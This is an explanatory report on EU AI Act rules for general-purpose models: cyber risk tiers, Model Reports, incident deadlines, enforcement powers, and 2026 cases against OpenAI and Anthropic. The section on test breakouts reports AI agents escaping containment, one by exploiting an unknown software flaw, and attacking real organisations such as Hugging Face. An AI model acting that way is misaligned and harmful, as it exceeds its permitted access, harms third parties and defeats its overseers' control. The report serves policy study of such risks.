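| Tier | What the model can do | Share of 50 simulated networks it breaks into | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed up a skilled attacker's routine work | Under 10% | Train it to refuse attacks and monitor its use |
| 2 | Help people with little training attack weakly defended organisations | 10–50% | Add filters and limit the strongest abilities to vetted security firms |
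| 3 | Break into well-defended organisations with little human help | Over 50% | No general release |

If the model breaks into 21 of the 50 networks, or 42%, it is in tier 2. The provider must also add a safety margin, because the tests may have underestimated the model, its abilities may improve later, or attackers may bypass the safeguards. With a margin of ten percentage points, the provider treats any result above 40% as tier 3 and cannot release the model generally. A competitor with a margin of five points could release the same model. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but lets each company choose the number.

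If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This applies to further development and the company's own use as well as to release. The safeguards must withstand jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its restrictions) and fine-tuning, a requirement that is hard to meet for a model with public weights.

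A thief can run a stolen model without the provider's filters and monitoring, so the provider must plan for theft by insiders and by a team of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million. State hackers can easily exceed that budget, and the provider decides whether to plan for them. The provider does not need these protections if the weights of a more capable model are already public.

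Someone inside the company has to be able to object. The Code's model arrangement makes one executive responsible for managing the risks and another, who has no responsibility for research or products, responsible for monitoring them. A board committee oversees both.

### What the AI Office receives

By the day of release, the provider must give the AI Office a Model Report. According to the European Commission's page for providers, it files the report through a secure platform. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what conditions would invalidate that reasoning, and how the provider decided to proceed. It must also include the test results and at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test.

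Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but not to find rare behaviour. If the model cheated in 2% of its attempts, five random samples would include an instance of cheating only about 10% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples and probably should.

Providers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The office may receive the justification on the day people start using the model, or up to 15 business days later if it believes the provider is acting in good faith and has received an interim report. If the hospital scenario turned out to rest on a bad assumption, the office would find out after the launch. It could still demand that the provider restrict the model, but this would do little if the weights had been published.

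Providers can also skip some of the work, such as giving outside evaluators access to a new model, if the model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on simple benchmarks and nothing else suggests it is more dangerous. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference if the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable, so the reference may never have gone through the procedure itself. This exemption is reasonable for small successors to well-understood models, but it relies on simple benchmarks to detect the ability that makes a model dangerous, which may be narrow.

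After release, the provider must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must update the Model Report when its justification weakens, and usually every six months for its most capable models. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

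| Harm | Days after the provider learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 |

In the hospital example, the provider has five days to report the attack, or two if it permanently disrupts the hospital's operation. Updates are due at least every four weeks after that, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. But the provider may never learn that its model was involved, because criminals do not disclose which chatbot they used and the hospital usually cannot tell.

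### Whether companies should decide what is acceptable

Letting companies set the levels has practical advantages, since they know their models best and different approaches can compete while nobody has a proven method. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, accept both points but argue that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk society takes. Their memo reports on a meeting at Oxford University, where experts from government, industry, academia and civil society agreed that the current mix of company, government and outside control was probably not the best one.

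Competition is the main reason, because it rewards providers for setting lax risk levels, and the pressure is greatest for the most capable models. The risks also add up across providers. If the provider in the hospital example and nine competitors each accept up to €10 million of extra expected harm a year, together they accept up to €100 million, though nobody decided that this total was acceptable. Caputo and colleagues therefore want a common standard that lets regulators see the total and each company's share.

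The memo recommends starting with cybersecurity when setting numerical tiers. Organisations have long experience managing the risk, and many attacks already get reported. Small harms should also appear before large ones, since attackers will break into weak systems before they can break into strong ones. For loss of control or damage to public information, the numbers would be too uncertain, so the memo recommends tiers based on scenarios instead. For example, the top tier would mean that a harmful scenario had fully come true, and lower tiers that parts of it had.

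Once an authority has set the limit, it can let companies choose their safeguards or prescribe them. A company with a choice can pick the cheapest combination that meets the limit, which gives it a reason to invent better safeguards. Prescribing them is safer if the regulator does not trust the company's calculations. The memo suggests that protection against the theft of model weights may be worth requiring whatever it costs.

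In other dangerous industries, government agencies rather than companies commonly define acceptable risk, and companies must prove that they meet the standard. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, found this in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. American nuclear operators must keep the frequency of serious reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. France's threshold is ten times stricter. For a country with 50 reactors, the American limit allows one such accident every 200 years on average, and the French limit one every 2,000. Britain relies less on numbers and requires each plant to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

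Behrens and Özcan describe AI as an industry that mostly governs itself. The final Code, published after their analysis, partly changes this by requiring signatories to write down their risk levels, justify them and show them to an authority that can now impose fines. But the authority still has not said what level of risk is unacceptable.

Nuclear regulators can enforce a limit of 1 in 10,000 because engineers can calculate how a reactor's pumps, valves and power supplies fail. No one can yet calculate how often a general-purpose model will help an attacker, so an official number set too early might only make a guess look precise. The AI Office could start by comparing the cyber tiers in the Frameworks it receives and publishing a common set of tests and a minimum safety margin. Two companies assessing the same model would then at least get the same result.

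### What experts rated highest

Uuk and colleagues' *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that providers could take. For each measure, the experts stated how far they agreed that it would be effective against particular systemic risks, and whether it was technically feasible. Three measures were among the highest rated:

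| Measure | Experts who agreed it was effective, depending on the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risk before deployment | 70–86% |
| Audits by third parties before deployment | 62–87% |

At least 91% of the experts thought every measure on the list was technically feasible, which suggests that feasibility did little to separate good measures from bad ones. The effectiveness ratings are also opinions, and they show how many experts agreed rather than how much harm a measure would prevent. A measure that 90% consider slightly useful could score higher than one that 60% consider essential.

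Even so, the results support the general design of the Code, which requires incident reports and risk assessment before release. The Code is weaker on outside audits, because a provider can release a model without an independent evaluator if it explains how it meets the Code's conditions for this. Companies also share security information mainly with the AI Office, so a competitor whose model might fail in the same way learns about an incident only if somebody passes the warning on.

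### Signatories, powers and staff

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all. This makes the AI Office's work harder, because it can check signatories against a known procedure, while Meta may choose its own way of meeting Article 55.

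The duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for high-risk systems. Under Article 92, it may also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give access, if necessary to the source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). It is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on the companies' results.

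According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, which has also opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build products on general-purpose AI models. The whistleblower channel may be valuable because insiders are often the only ones who know that a company ignored a test result.

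Before the enforcement powers began, the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030.

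If 15 providers each sent four Model Reports a year, and 20 members of the safety unit each spent 1,600 hours a year only on reviewing them, the unit would have about 530 hours for each of the 60 reports. That is enough time to read a report closely and question the company about it, but not to repeat a study as demanding as the laboratory trial of AI help with biology. Outside evaluators and the companies will therefore continue to produce most of the evidence.

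### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. His firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he had direct knowledge of the requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, published that weekend.

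One set of requests covered safety and security, independent evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The other set consisted of requests for summaries of training data and an account of how companies follow EU copyright law. Mondaq reports that these went to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55.

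If Mondaq's account is right, 30 companies received questions about copyright, and probably only a few of the largest developers had to answer the ones about safety. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Some news reports, such as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), instead gave the impression that the EU had questioned dozens of companies because of the summer's hacking incidents.

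A request for information is an early step in enforcement. Under Article 91, the Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself.

### Models that broke out during tests

In mid-July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models left OpenAI's closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the agent acted on its own initiative. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), it got out by exploiting an unknown flaw in internal software, then compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called the breach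 unprecedented.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. Its testing partner, Irregular, had set up the tests wrongly, so the models had real internet access instead of a simulated one. The models used simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and poorly protected services. This fits the prediction that AI attacks would reach weak targets first. OpenAI's case fits it less well, because the agent found a previously unknown flaw.

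The two cases call for different remedies. OpenAI's agent got through a barrier. In Anthropic's tests the barrier was missing, and better checks on the test set-up would have prevented the intrusions. But in both cases the models went on to attack real organisations, which a well-designed model should not do just because it can.

The Next Web quotes Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI calling the Hugging Face breach a warning about two of the four specified risks, cyber offence and loss of control. The overlap matters for the procedure because a provider whose cyber scenarios included only criminal customers would have concentrated on refusals, filters and identity checks. Those measures would not have stopped an agent that attacked a third party during a test.

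The testing duties can add to this danger. To find out what a model can do, evaluators need a version with few safeguards, and they need to give it good tools and a realistic target. An escape does the most harm under these same conditions. Giving more outside organisations access also creates more places from which a model can escape. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the incidents Virkkunen listed to the scientific panel in October included some at independent evaluation organisations. Outside testing is still worth having, because the alternative is to trust each company's own results, but a company that sends a model to evaluators should check their containment as carefully as its own.

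### Whether the research exemption applies

The Act's risk tiers for AI systems did not help here, because nobody had declared a use for the models and the harm came before release. The Act exempts research and development before release, so some lawyers argue that it did not apply to the models that escaped, according to Punto Informatico.

A Commission official told the same outlet that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This protects ordinary research, but if the duties begin only with the escape, the provider had no duty under the Act to prevent it. The Commission could then punish the provider for a slow report or a poor response, but hardly for the inadequate barrier.

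A stronger argument starts from the wording of Article 55, which covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The reference to development would mean little if the duties began only at release. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* summarises a similar argument by Farrell, who holds that the Act covers cyber risks over a model's whole life, including its first training run, if the provider plans to release it in the EU. The Code also applies before release. A signatory may continue development only if the risks are acceptable, and must track serious incidents both before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so it is awkward for them to argue that its duties started only at release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so a court would decide the point from the Act.

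The companies could answer that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research before release. On this view, Article 55 covers a model's development only after the model is on the market, for example when the provider trains it further. That reading is possible, but it would mean that the Act does not regulate a new model during its most dangerous period. It would also give companies an incentive to keep powerful models inside their own laboratories.

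The Commission might also rely on the Act's rule that the research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But legislators wrote this rule with planned trials in mind, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on real patients. Anthropic's testers thought they were running a simulation, and OpenAI's agent was supposed to stay inside a closed environment, so the Commission would have to persuade a court that a test can become a real-world test by accident.

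The Commission could avoid much of this argument by looking at models already on sale. Under the Code, a provider must update a Model Report if an incident with a similar model undermines its reasons for calling the risks acceptable. An escape by an unreleased model may show that similar released models are more dangerous than the company thought, and the research exemption does not cover models that customers already use. The Commission would need evidence that the models are alike, which it can demand from the company.

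Another difficulty is that the Hugging Face breach and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened before the Commission could impose fines. A case would probably be easier to win if it concerned faults that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that the company had failed to correct.

### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

In October, Virkkunen announced that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her as saying that companies under competitive pressure might release products they had not tested enough, and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed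 their risk assessments since. KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent each company two requests in all and received their replies on 24 November.

The October requests were not a formal investigation, although some reports had already described them as an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites people familiar with the matter who expected the Commission to open proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that the Commission may rely on the reference to development in Article 55. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined anyone.

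The decision is also political. In July, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies. Before the Commission's powers began, researchers and civil society groups had urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

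For a company with €30 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €900 million, about as much as Google's. An order to change how the company contains models during tests might improve safety more than a fine, since it would also apply to the next model. But if the companies challenge such an order, the Court of Justice would have to decide whether the Act applies inside the laboratory, which could take years.
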